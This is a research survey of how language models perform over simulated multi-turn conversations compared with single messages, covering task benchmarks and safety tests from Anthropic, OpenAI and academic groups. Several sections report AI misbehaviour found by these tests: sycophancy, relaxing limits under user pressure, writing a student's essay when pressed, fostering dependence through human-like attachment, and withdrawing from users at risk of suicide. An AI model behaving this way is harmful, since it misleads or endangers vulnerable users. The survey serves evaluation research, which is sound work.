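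A language model judged whether each request had been fully met, which measured task success, and rated the quality of each conversation on correctness, consistency, relevance, efficiency and adaptability. The rank correlation between success and quality was 0.23, which is uncertain with only nine models, but some models ranked very differently on the two measures. GPT-5.4-mini came first on quality and second to last on success, meeting 56.3% of requests. GLM-5.2 came seventh on quality and second on success, meeting 67.9%.

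GPT-5.4-mini made the fewest calls to web services, which improved its efficiency, and its answers were consistent with what it found. An efficient, consistent answer may still not be what the user asked for. In one conversation, the model scored 0.925 out of 1 for quality but failed all three requests.

A known flaw in the success judge might have contributed. The judge is given only the evidence gathered for the current request, so it may wrongly fail a model that reuses something it looked up earlier. But GPT-5.4-mini also had the lowest success rate on the opening request, when there was nothing to reuse. The quality ratings are probably the weaker measure, since they agreed less with human ratings than the success verdicts did.

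One score measures quality and the other measures outcome, but both come from the same conversations, with the same simulated user and the same judge model. The distinction between quality and outcome is separate from the one between replies and conversations, because a tester could also rate the quality of a single reply or check whether it gives the right train time. So if a single-turn test of quality disagrees with a simulated test of task completion, the number of turns may not be the reason.

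*ToolTurns* also allows a comparison between single requests and whole conversations under the same criterion. Models ranked in almost the same order by the share of single requests they met as by the share of conversations in which they met all three, with a correlation of 0.97. Some of that agreement is built in, because both figures use the same verdicts, and a request can take several messages. The absolute figures differed much more. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model on both counts, met 69.6% of single requests but all three in only 39.8% of conversations. Independent failures would have given about 34%, so its failures tended to cluster in the same conversations.

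## Language models given the same task in one message and over a simulated conversation

Comparing single requests with whole conversations works best when the task is the same in both. A tester can take a problem with a known answer and either state it in one message or spread it over several. Laban and Hayashi (2025) did this with fifteen language models in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, and several groups have since tried to explain the results.

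### A snowball problem in five pieces

In one of the problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long it takes him to have 60. Eight melt each hour, so the pile grows by 12 an hour and reaches 60 in five hours.

Laban and Hayashi cut such instructions into pieces called *shards*. The first shard always states the aim, here to find out how long Jay will take to get ready for a snowball fight. The other four add that the fight is with a sister, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, the target is 60, and 2 melt every 15 minutes.

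GPT-4o-mini, a small model, simulates the user and has all the shards. It opens with the first, and at each later turn it picks the shard that best fits the conversation and rephrases it. The system under test isn't told that more details will follow. After four messages, it might work out that Jay needs three hours, which is correct given everything said so far, and then have to drop that answer when the user mentions the melting. Whenever a reply contains a full answer, a program extracts and scores it. The conversation ends when an answer is correct or the shards run out.

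This rule favours the conversation, since a model can make several attempts there but only one when the whole instruction comes in one message. Laban and Hayashi also ran a control in which the model received all the shards as a list in one message. If splitting the instruction into shards had lost information, scores would drop in this control too.

The study ran 600 instructions from six tasks ten times each per model and condition, producing more than 200,000 conversations. The table shows the score for each task, averaged across models. Answers to the first four tasks are marked right or wrong, while answers to the last two are scored for quality from 0 to 100.

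| Task | Full instruction | All shards at once | One shard per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Database queries | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| Calls to web services | 90 | 89 | 51 |
| School maths | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Captions for tables | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Summaries with citations | 22 | 21 | 14 |

When models received all the shards in one message, they kept 95.1% of their score on the full instruction. When they received one shard per turn, their scores fell by a relative average of 39%, where a drop from 90 to 45 would count as 50%.

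GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had trouble even when the instruction came in only two pieces, so the fall does not require many turns. But their scores did not fall when they translated a document that arrived two sentences at a time, which shows that several turns alone are not enough to cause it. Each new pair of sentences can be translated without changing the earlier translations, whereas learning that the snowballs melt changes the whole answer.

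### Best runs and worst runs

Laban and Hayashi split the fall into two parts using the ten scores *S* that a model gets on the same instruction:

aptitude *A* = 90th percentile of *S*

unreliability *U* = 90th percentile of *S* − 10th percentile of *S*

Aptitude is roughly how well the model does in its best runs, and unreliability is the gap between its best and worst runs. Both are averaged over all instructions. Aptitude was 16% lower in the sharded conversation than with the full instruction, and unreliability was 112% higher. In conversation, the best and worst runs on the same instruction were about 50 points apart.

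These measures are rather coarse for tasks with right and wrong answers. If a model solves a problem in two runs out of ten, its 90th percentile score is 100 and its 10th is 0, so its aptitude and unreliability are both 100. It gets the same figures if it solves the problem in eight runs out of ten. Most of a large fall in the success rate can appear as unreliability simply because of how the measures work.

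The split shows that models often failed on problems that they solved in other runs of the same kind of conversation, so spreading out the information made these problems harder but not impossible. Making word choice as predictable as possible, in both the simulator and the system under test, did not help much. Unreliability in conversation was still about 30 points, while GPT-4o's unreliability on full instructions dropped to 2.8. A small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

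### Results for newer models

The fifteen models included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released by the spring of 2025 and since replaced. In September 2026, Chen, Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) with eight models, some of them much newer, and 414 of the same tasks, all with right and wrong answers. Average accuracy was 91.7% with the whole task in one message and 55.4% over several turns, a relative fall of 40%.

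A large change in programming is not visible in the average. The table gives the accuracy of three of the newer models, first in one message and then over several turns.

| Task | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 97% → 88% | 96% → 93% | 98% → 95% |
| Database queries | 94% → 42% | 94% → 43% | 93% → 36% |
| Calls to web services | 95% → 51% | 87% → 41% | 94% → 38% |
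| School maths | 95% → 65% | 95% → 77% | 98% → 56% |

Chen and colleagues suggest that progress in conversational and agentic coding explains the good programming results. The other tasks remain hard when the information arrives gradually. (The levels are not directly comparable with those from 2025, because Chen and colleagues scored only the final reply, while Laban and Hayashi accepted a correct answer at any turn.)

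The maths row shows a difference between systems that doesn't appear when they are tested with single messages. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Luna when given the whole problem in one message. Over several turns it scored about 20 points lower, which is too large a gap to be explained by chance with 103 problems.

The scores in the database row, by contrast, are suspiciously similar. Five of the eight models solved either 45 or 46 of the 107 database tasks in conversation, although they differ a good deal in size. The scores would probably vary more if the models' own abilities set the limit. A shared obstacle, such as unclear wording in the shards or strict grading of the queries, may be holding them down.

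In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models on all six of the original tasks. On a scale from 0 to 100, average scores were lower in sharded conversations than with full instructions by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 19.3 for the older GPT-4o. The largest drop was 22.4 points, for the small model Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 scored highest with full instructions but didn't have the smallest drop, so the best model in a single-turn test isn't necessarily the one whose score drops least in conversation.

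The size of the fall also depends on the kind of task. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, tested ten models that look up documents before answering questions such as when the director of a certain film was born. When the user simulator gave the clues one at a time, scores fell by an average of 11.7% if the search used everything the user had said so far, and by 16.3% if it used only the latest message. Some search methods found worse documents when the question was rewritten as a list of conversational clues, even if all the clues came in one message, so part of the loss was not caused by spreading the clues over several turns.

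### The same history for every model

Sharded conversations use a live context, whereas *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, March 2026) used a fixed context and scored a single reply at the end.

Graf and colleagues took requests from AlpacaEval, an existing single-turn test, and put up to seven related exchanges before each one. A language model wrote the user's earlier requests, and an older model, GPT-4, answered them. The AlpacaEval request, which came last, makes sense without these exchanges. GPT-4.1 then judged the tested model's reply against the one GPT-4 had given when it received that request alone. The win rates, which they adjusted for length, can be compared with those from the ordinary single-turn test.

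| Model | Win rate without earlier turns | Win rate with earlier turns | Wins against its own single-turn reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 88.5% | 83.5% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.5% | 82.1% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 82.5% | 42.0% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 60.1% | 52.4% | 34.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3% | 18.7% | 40.2% |

These drops are far smaller than those in sharded conversations. GPT-5 Chat led the other two OpenAI models by five points in the single-turn test but by less than two when the test included earlier turns, so adding a conversation made these models harder to tell apart.

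In the last column, the judge compared each model's reply after the conversation with its own reply to the request alone. A figure below 50% means the conversation made the reply worse. Even GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 gave clearly worse replies after the conversation, although their win rates against GPT-4 hardly fell or even rose. Comparing a model with itself may be more sensitive, because a strong model can lose a little quality and still beat GPT-4 easily. But the self-comparison does not adjust for length, so if the judge favours longer replies and models write shorter ones late in a conversation, some of the apparent loss is only a difference in length.

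When every model receives the same earlier messages, a model can't get an easier user by asking better questions, and the simulator can't reword the task between runs. Graf and colleagues also tried using a weaker model's answers in the earlier messages, which changed the scores but usually not the order of the models.

As with any fixed context, the test cannot measure how a model handles its own mistakes. For example, a model that would have answered three hours for Jay's snowballs in its second reply cannot make that mistake here, because GPT-4 has already written the reply. The test also cannot measure whether the model would have asked for missing details. The final request is complete, so the model never has to put a task together from several messages.

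Graf and colleagues' setup differs from the sharded conversations in both the source of the history and how the model receives the task. Comparing their small falls with the 39% fall therefore cannot show which difference matters more.

### Misread intentions

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models can still do the tasks but misunderstand what the user wants. When the user adds a detail without objecting to the previous answer, for example, a model may take this as approval. They write the chance of a reply *R*, given the conversation *C*, as

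P(*R* | *C*) = Σ P(*R* | *I*) · P(*I* | *C*)

where the sum is over everything the user might intend, *I*. The first factor is how likely the model is to give that reply when the intention is clear, and the second is how likely it is to infer that intention from the conversation. Liu and colleagues argue that only the second factor gets worse in conversation. They add that larger models can't solve the problem, because the user has left out information that no model can recover.

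That last step doesn't fit the experiment, because the user has stated every shard by the end of a sharded conversation. Unless the simulator has garbled something, the model has all the information. The fall in programming scores has also become much smaller in some newer models.

Their experiment is more persuasive. They revealed the shards in a logical order, to rule out confusion from a strange sequence, and GPT-5.2 still fell from a reported 92.7% to 48.5%. When a second model, the mediator, rewrote the conversation as one complete request before passing it on, GPT-5.2 reached 72.6% and GPT-4o-mini rose from 53.6% to 73.9%. A tool that stored facts from the conversation and supplied them again raised GPT-4o-mini only to 56.5%, so the difficulty was apparently not that the model forgot what the user had said.

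But the mediator changes several things at once. It puts the whole task into one message, clarifies the wording and hides the model's earlier replies. One of its rules was to ignore those replies. Its success is therefore equally consistent with the view that the earlier replies lower the model's performance. The rules also came from examples of the same simulated user, so the mediator might help less with people who express themselves differently.

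Chen and colleagues tested misreading more directly. In one of their examples, a shopper wants four bags, suggests buying two instead, and then decides to stay with four, so the correct total does not change. Average accuracy was 55.4% without this kind of reversal and 47.4% with it. When the user instead asked two harmless questions about the requirement, accuracy was 51.0%, so about half of the drop came from the interruption itself. The wrong answers often contained the rejected detail.

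Models therefore sometimes treat a requirement as valid merely because someone mentioned it. They also do so outside a conversation, since accuracy fell from 91.7% to 84.2% when a single message contained the task, the suggestion and its rejection. The 36-point fall that Chen and colleagues found does not include this kind of misreading, because their ordinary sharded conversations contain no rejected suggestions.

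### The model's own earlier replies

Laban and Hayashi noticed that models did worse when they gave a full answer early. In programming and maths, conversations scored an average of 30.9 when the first full answer came in the first fifth of the turns and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. Correct programs were also 27% longer after a conversation than after a single message, perhaps because the models kept patching an old draft. Neither finding proves that early answers caused the failures, since a hard problem might lead to both an early guess and a wrong result.

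In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) took maths conversations in which the problem was split across several user messages and replaced the model's earlier replies with a short placeholder. They left the user's messages unchanged. Accuracy partly recovered. In some of the conversations where this corrected the answer, the model had originally invented a detail in an early reply and relied on it from then on.

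Huang and colleagues also looked for this in real chats. In one, a user who had received code for plotting data by one method asked for a different method, and the model carried over a setting that only suited the first. A language model found problems of this kind in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2, or 14.3%. When Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the problem disappeared in all 96 cases they retested. They conclude that the content of the replies caused the problems, rather than the length of the conversation. However, this result was almost certain in advance, because a model cannot carry over an error from a reply that has been removed.

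Li and colleagues used a stronger control for length, replacing each earlier reply with either the single word "Acknowledged" or that word repeated to the length of the original. On the same 264 conversations, both versions raised scores by about 7 points out of 100, so the improvement did not come from shortening the history.

Over all 2,973 conversations, the short version raised the average score by only 2.7 points. The average gap between full instructions and sharded conversations was about 19 points, so removing the replies recovered roughly a seventh of it. The average combines effects in opposite directions:

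- In calls to web services, scores rose by 22.3 points.
- In programming they fell by 13.3 points, perhaps because a draft that needs one correction is more useful than no draft.
- DeepSeek V3.2 lost 14.9 points across all tasks.

On tasks with right and wrong answers, removing the earlier replies turned 51% of the failures into successes and 15% of the successes into failures. Some of these changes would have happened on any second attempt. To check for this, Li and colleagues also reran the last reply with nothing removed in 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B. Removing the earlier replies still produced much better results than rerunning alone.

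*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (November 2026) reports that the assistant's replies can also mislead a second model, one meant to help with the final answer by summarising what the user wanted. On a set of 20 hard maths problems, the assistant solved 60% without the summariser, 80% when the summariser read only the user's messages, and 40% when it could also read the assistant's replies. On database tasks, the corresponding figures were 4%, 32% and 8%. In programming, the assistant solved 16% without the summariser and 11% when the summariser could read the replies. These are single runs on few problems.

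The harm from removing the assistant's earlier replies depends on whether later turns need them. In the telephone-support tasks by Barres and colleagues, the assistant's turns contain the results of its checks on the customer's account and phone. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* reports that every model's success rate dropped to zero when these turns were removed. Problems sharded across several user messages are unusual in that those messages alone contain the whole task.

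### When the simulator changes the task

The control with all shards in one message shows that splitting an instruction does little harm, but it doesn't test the effect of the simulator rephrasing each shard. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* reports that the simulator sometimes changed a condition, made it ambiguous or left out a vital detail. A model that correctly answers the altered question gets no credit.

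To find such cases, the researchers selected the problems that GPT-5-mini had failed most often in conversation. They then used GPT-5 to compare the simulated user's messages in failed conversations with the original question and check whether they contained enough information to solve it. GPT-5 flagged the messages as insufficient for 3 of 23 maths problems, 6 of 25 programming problems and none of 25 database problems, or 9 of 73 (about 12%) overall. The true number may be higher, because GPT-5 flagged only clear cases.

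In their own, more reassuring check, Laban and Hayashi had inspected 200 sharded conversations by hand and judged 97.8% of them valid despite occasional slips. They concluded that simulation errors could explain a fall of at most about 2 points.

The two results conflict less than they appear to because they cover different samples. Laban and Hayashi's percentage refers to conversations in general, including successful ones, while the later check covered problems chosen because models kept failing them. If the simulator spoils a problem, models will fail it repeatedly, so such problems will be over-represented in the later sample. The hand inspection also found errors in the same types of task as the later check, judging 4% of the maths and programming conversations invalid and none of the database ones.

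Models failed about 40% of the sharded maths conversations in 2025. If the 4% of conversations that were invalid were all among these failures, they made up roughly 10% of them. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes of their own, so the simulator's mistakes account for a growing share of the remaining failures. A tester who compares two strong programming models in this way could end up measuring mainly how often the simulator made mistakes with each one.

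Counting missing information may still understate the simulator's influence. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* also ran the small model GPT-5.4-mini on all 107 database tasks, not just hard ones.

| What the model received | Database tasks solved |
|---|---|
| The original question | 94.4% |
| The user's side of the conversation, joined into one message | 63.6% |
| The conversation without the model's own replies | 69.2% |
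| The full conversation | 56.1% |
| A summary of the task made from the user's messages, with the parts of its work judged correct | 75.7% |

Most of the drop already appears in the second row, where the model receives everything at once and has no earlier replies to mislead it. In Laban and Hayashi's control, models kept about 92% of their score on database tasks. A likely reason for the difference is that their control used the shards as written, while the joined messages here used the simulator's wording. Most of these messages apparently contained the necessary information, since GPT-5 had rejected no database problems and the summary recovered some of the loss. But a model may need precise wording to return exactly the columns the grading requires.

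### Dividing up the fall

Laban and Hayashi tried another condition that helps separate the causes. After an ordinary sharded conversation, the user restated all the shards in a final message, and the model could answer once more. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini this way on the four tasks with right and wrong answers.

| Condition | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Full instruction | 93.0 | 86.8 |
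| All shards at once | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| Conversation, then all shards again | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| Conversation only | 59.1 | 50.4 |

GPT-4o scored 33.9 points lower when it received the task over a simulated conversation than when it received it in one message. Splitting up the instruction accounts for 2.1 of those points. Restating everything in the last message recovered 17.5. The other 14.3 were still lost, so they must come from the earlier conversation, which consists of the user's scattered messages and the model's own replies. For GPT-4o-mini, the corresponding figures are 2.4, 16.1 and 17.9.

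About half of the fall therefore depends on how the information arrived. This is an upper estimate, because the restatement also gave the models an extra attempt and may have corrected some of the simulator's wording. The rest is the lasting effect of the earlier conversation, for which the models are mostly responsible. These shares depend on the order in which the causes are removed, as in the four-part split of the gap between reply scores and conversation scores. Li and colleagues removed the replies first and recovered only about a seventh of the fall, though with other models and tasks.

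The tasks are hard because information is withheld, but scores also depend on how the models respond to this. Someone told only that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour can ask for more information. Models that delayed their first answer did much better in maths and programming, though their average of 64.4 was still well below the 80 or so that models reached with full instructions. Some newer models lose only about three points in programming when they receive the same pieces one at a time, so much of the original fall in that task was evidently due to weaknesses in the models of the time and not an inevitable result of gradual delivery.

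The simulator causes little of the fall in scores in most tasks. The clearest evidence is from captions and summaries, where Laban and Hayashi did not use a language model to play the user, so nothing reworded the shards. Scores still fell by about a third, much as they did in maths and programming. Invalid conversations can explain about 4 points of the 20 to 30 point fall in maths and programming.

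Database queries are the exception. GPT-5.4-mini lost 38 points on them, and the best attempt to reconstruct the task from the simulated user's messages recovered only 19 of them. Up to half of the loss could therefore be due to the messages, and the near-identical scores of very different models also suggest a problem with the messages. It is a separate question whether real users would reveal a task this way. Laban and Hayashi expect real conversations to go worse, because their simulated user never gives up and eventually supplies every detail.

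## Safety-relevant behaviour that appears over several turns

Safety testers check whether an assistant that handles isolated messages well encourages dependence or gives harmful advice later in a conversation. These failures differ from losing track of a maths problem over several messages, which leads to a wrong answer.

### Assistants that present themselves as human

Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, counted how often assistants behaved as if they were human. They looked for 14 behaviours of four kinds: claiming to be a person, claiming to have a body, expressing inner states such as feelings, and building a relationship with the user. Some of these, such as using the word "I", are fairly harmless, but others, such as expressing attachment, may make users dependent on the assistant.

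The researchers wrote 120 casual questions meant to draw out these behaviours, such as what the assistant liked doing as a child, and adapted each one to eight scenarios, from friendship to planning a trip. Each of the resulting 960 messages opened a five-turn conversation with each of four systems from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the user, with instructions that described the scenario and tone and specified that the conversation was not adversarial. Three language models judged every reply, and a behaviour counted if at least two detected it. For first-person pronouns, a program did the counting instead.

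For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came in turns two to five. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that testers need several turns to detect such behaviour. But a behaviour that is equally likely in every reply would give the same result. If each reply independently has a 10% chance of showing the behaviour, it will first appear after the opening turn in about 76% of the five-turn conversations that contain it. That share stays above half for any rate below about 48%. Only two behaviours appeared in more than half of the messages from all four systems, so a constant rate could easily account for the result in nine of the 14 behaviours.

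If a behaviour occurs in 10% of replies, a single-turn test with the same 960 openings would still detect it about 96 times. The test would underestimate how many users encounter the behaviour, because at that rate about 41% of five-turn conversations would contain it. This difference matters for safety, but it does not mean that the assistant's behaviour changes as the conversation goes on.

Ibrahim and colleagues also found that a reply was more likely to contain human-like behaviour if the previous one did, especially for the rarer kinds. The assistant may be continuing in the style it has already adopted. But these behaviours were more common in conversations about friendship and life coaching, which would also make neighbouring replies resemble each other.

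In a separate experiment, 1,101 people chatted for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one instructed to show many of the behaviours and the other to show few. People rated the more human-like version 4 out of 5 on a human-likeness survey, compared with 3.25 for the other. The reported figure is 14.9% higher, which is correct only if the difference is taken as a share of the five-point scale. People who used the more human-like version also described the chatbot in more human terms. The behaviours therefore affect how people see an assistant, but the experiment did not test whether real users prompt these behaviours as often as the simulated user did.

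### Single messages and conversations about self-harm

Company safety reports allow a more direct comparison between the two levels. In December 2025, Anthropic published results from three tests on suicide and self-harm. It ran all three without the standing instructions (the system prompt) that its app claude.ai puts before every conversation. The table shows how often each model responded appropriately.

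| Model | Single messages with clear risk | Multi-turn scenarios | Continuing a real conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |

The three models' scores differ by at most 1.5 points on single messages, but by up to 30 points in the multi-turn scenarios. Scores near 100% leave little room for differences, but comparing failures also shows a larger gap in the multi-turn scenarios. Opus 4.5 had half as many failures as the older Opus 4.1 on single messages, and about a third as many in the multi-turn scenarios.

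The last column shows the largest differences, although this test needs no simulated user. Anthropic took real conversations between users and older Claude models, some of which had gone badly, and had each new model continue them as if the earlier replies were its own. Because the earlier turns are fixed, the test measures whether a model can recover from a bad start, not how often it would get into one. The users had chosen to share these conversations, so they may not be typical. If some came from Opus 4.1, its low score may partly reflect that conversations were chosen because it had done badly in them.

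The same model can also do well in simulated conversations but poorly when continuing real ones. Anthropic tested for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, by having one Claude model act out a scenario with another over dozens of exchanges. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 each scored 70 to 85% lower (better) than Opus 4.1. But when they continued older real conversations, they corrected course appropriately only 10%, 16.5% and 37% of the time, respectively. Anthropic attributes the difference between the models partly to having trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, sometimes to a degree that users might find excessive.

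Newer models show the same gap between single messages and conversations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September with Claude Fable 5.1, gives results for both in two areas, suicide and self-harm and child safety. In each cell below, the first figure is for the model without a system prompt and the second is for the model on claude.ai, where Mythos 5 was not available.

| Model | Self-harm, single messages | Self-harm, conversations | Child safety, single messages | Child safety, conversations |
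|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 99.30% → 100% | 60% → 94% | 99.90% → 99.98% | 84% → 100% |
| Opus 5 | 99.28% → 100% | 69% → 90% | 100% → 100% | 86% → 99% |
| Sonnet 5 | 98.80% → 99.82% | 63% → 90% | 99.95% → 99.89% | 88% → 96% |
| Fable 5 | 99.34% → 99.91% | 58% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 88% → 98% |
| Mythos 5 | 99.67% | 54% | 100% | 89% |

Fable 5.1 is no longer the latest model, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor in November.

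Independent failures on individual replies cannot easily explain the gap between the two tests. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 failed on 0.7% of single messages about self-harm. If each reply in a conversation had the same chance of failing, independently of the others, conversations would need about 73 replies each for 40% of them to fail. Something else must make the conversations harder, and the two tests differ in several ways besides length.

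In the single-turn test, Anthropic uses fixed prompts in seven languages and counts a reply as harmless if it does not help with the harm in question. In the multi-turn test, its policy experts specify a persona, aims and tactics for a simulated user, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, writes that user's messages. The simulated user tries to steer the assistant gradually towards a harmful outcome. The assistant must meet subject-specific criteria for appropriate behaviour throughout, so one bad reply can make the whole conversation count as a failure.

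"Appropriate" can also be a stricter standard than "harmless". In the 2025 tests, Anthropic checked whether the model asked clarifying questions, offered help without being overbearing, and avoided both refusing too much and sharing too much. An assistant that gives no dangerous information but never asks whether the person is safe could be scored as harmless but not appropriate. The difference between 99% and 60% therefore does not measure the effect of conversation length. The fall from 86% for Opus 4.5 in 2025 to 60% for Fable 5.1 also does not by itself show that the models got worse, because Anthropic routinely revises these tests. However, Anthropic did report some regressions in this area in its June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

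### More failures, but not always clearer differences

The conversations exposed many more failures than the single messages, but they did not distinguish the newer models better. Without a system prompt, the conversation scores for self-harm range from 54% to 69%, with margins of error between 9 and 14 points, so no two models clearly differ. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, yet their scores are 4 points apart. The single-turn test has margins of about 0.3 points and separates Sonnet 5 from Mythos 5, though they differ by less than one point.

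Adding the system prompt raised Fable 5.1's score on self-harm by 34 points in conversations but by only 0.7 points on single messages. This is the clearest case in the card of a real difference between two systems that is large in conversation scores and looks trivial in single-message scores. A developer who tested only single messages might reasonably conclude that the model hardly needs those instructions.

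Anthropic's reviewers also read the conversations and found that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user intended, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. A test of one message and one reply can detect the first fault but not the second, because there is no earlier limit to relax.

OpenAI's published figures are harder to compare between whole conversations and single replies. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 met its standards in 92% of more than 1,000 challenging mental-health conversations, up from 27% for the previous version. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary use. Without a matching set of isolated messages, readers also cannot tell whether the previous version had trouble with the conversations or with the subject. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, responds more safely than its predecessor,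 including in severe cases where the danger emerges from the wider context rather than an explicit request, which a single message without that context could not test.

### A simulated user that keeps trying

ImpactBench, the wellbeing benchmark that Archiwaranguprok and colleagues published in October 2026, covers a much wider range of behaviour. Of its 809 criteria, 460 concern desirable behaviour, such as encouraging users to think for themselves, and 349 concern harmful behaviour, such as undermining their relationships with other people. Ten models each held 4,854 conversations of up to six turns. On average they showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%.

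The models' scores also varied more on avoiding harm (29.8% to 68.4%) than on desirable behaviour (59.2% to 75.1%). With this many conversations, small differences can be detected. For example, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 2.1 points higher than GPT-5.6 Luna on avoiding harm (95% interval 0.4 to 3.8), although the interval does not account for how much scores would vary if the conversations were run again.

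A fault can appear partway through a conversation and be gone by the end. In one example, a simulated user asked GPT-5.6 Terra for help choosing between a stable job and an offer in another city. Terra first suggested ways to weigh the options. When the user became frustrated and demanded a definite answer, it wrote "Turn down this offer." After the user objected, Terra wrote that it had been too certain and went back to discussing the trade-offs. A judge who rated every reply in the live conversation would have caught the fault, which does not appear in the opening or final reply.

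In another conversation, a student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis statement and an outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but it wrote the whole essay when the student pressed it. It later refused to invent citations.

These conversations were designed to be demanding, with instructions that encouraged the simulator to persist and change tactics when the assistant deflected a request. Ten experts rated 86 sampled conversations and judged the user's pressure significant or extreme in 71% of their ratings. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues therefore warn against treating the failure rates as estimates of how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

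Even the overall figure does not show that behaviour gets worse as a conversation goes on. An assistant with a constant 10% chance of harmful behaviour in each of six replies would avoid it in 0.9⁶, or 53.1%, of conversations, the same as the benchmark average. The real models are surely less simple than this.

### A simulated user that learns

Some qualities depend on earlier turns even when the user applies no pressure. *KnowSim* tests whether an assistant gives people information they can absorb. In its example, a patient and a doctor both ask about the signs that one kind of lymphoma has turned into another. A dense answer may suit the doctor but overwhelm the patient.

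The simulator has a map of the concepts needed to understand the answer and which of them depend on others. The map also records whether the simulated user is unaware of each concept (0), struggling with it (1), partly familiar with it (2) or fully familiar with it (3). A good explanation raises the level by one, but missing prerequisites limit progress, and too much difficult material at once slows it. The updated map then determines what the user can say next. For example, the user cannot bring up a concept they are unaware of.

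The total *knowledge gain* is

KG = Σ max(0, *s*_T(*v*) − *s*₀(*v*))

summed over the concepts *v*, where *s*₀ is the user's level at the start and *s*_T the level at the end. The simulated user does not forget anything, so this is also the sum of the gains from the individual replies. It still has no equivalent in a test of isolated replies, because the value of an explanation depends on what the user has already learned from the same assistant. A clear explanation adds nothing if an earlier reply covered the concept fully, and little if earlier replies skipped the groundwork.

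*KnowSim* compared nine models with simulated novice, intermediate and advanced users, and the best model depended on the user's level. DeepSeek V4 gave novices the largest knowledge gain, at 15.5, but also overloaded them more than most models did. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best average rank with advanced users but came sixth on knowledge gain with novices, at 13.2. Of the concepts that assistants explained to novices, 65% were wasted because of missing prerequisites or overload, while 89% of those explained to advanced users were redundant. Averaging over all users would hide these opposite faults, and so would giving an explanation the same score regardless of who received it.

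### A persistent user or a long conversation

When an assistant does worse over several turns, the cause may be the length of the conversation, the user's insistence, or the number of chances to fail. A tester could separate these causes by making the same risky request at the start of one conversation, after five ordinary exchanges in another, and after five declined attempts in a third. Scoring only the reply to that request would keep the number of chances equal. If the assistant did worse after ordinary exchanges than at the start, the earlier conversation would matter even without pressure. If it did worse still after the declined attempts, insistence would matter too.

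None of the safety tests described here makes all three comparisons. Anthropic's simulated user steers towards harm as the conversation gets longer, so the results don't separate the effect of length from the effect of pressure. Anthropic's test on real histories scores how models continue a conversation without new pressure from a simulator, but the histories contain both earlier messages from troubled users and poor replies from older models.

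Archiwaranguprok and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of pressure. On a sample of 12 criteria and three models, they ran the simulator with and without general guidance to probe for failures. The failure rate was 35.9% without the guidance and 39.8% with it. The 95% interval for this 3.9-point difference runs from −3.7 to 12.0, so the guidance may have had no effect or a fairly large one. Most failures evidently did not depend on the guidance, but the scenarios also contain planned moves, such as challenging the assistant's previous answer, which may remain when the guidance is removed. The experiment did not vary the limit on conversation length, so it cannot show the effect of longer conversations.

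In other studies the users do not insist, but the effect of conversation length is still not isolated. The simulated user of Ibrahim and colleagues was not trying to make the system misbehave, so pressure is an unlikely explanation for the human-like behaviour in later turns. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), the open model OLMo-2-32B appeared to withdraw from users as they disclosed more risk factors for suicide, and it often failed to acknowledge what they had disclosed. These users were not repeating a request that the model had declined. Giving the model all the same risk factors in a single message would show whether it reacted to the disclosures themselves or to their being spread over several turns.

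Tests of task performance already use such controls, including the single message containing all the pieces in Laban and Hayashi's study and the harmless extra questions in Chen and colleagues' study.

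## Scores from simulated users compared with scores from people

The simulated users in safety tests push harder than most people would, but the tests might still rank assistants correctly. To check the ranking, researchers need both people and simulated users to try several systems, but one system is enough to check calibration, meaning whether the two groups' success rates match. Most studies have checked either ranking or calibration, but not both.

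### Nine assistants for maths and writing

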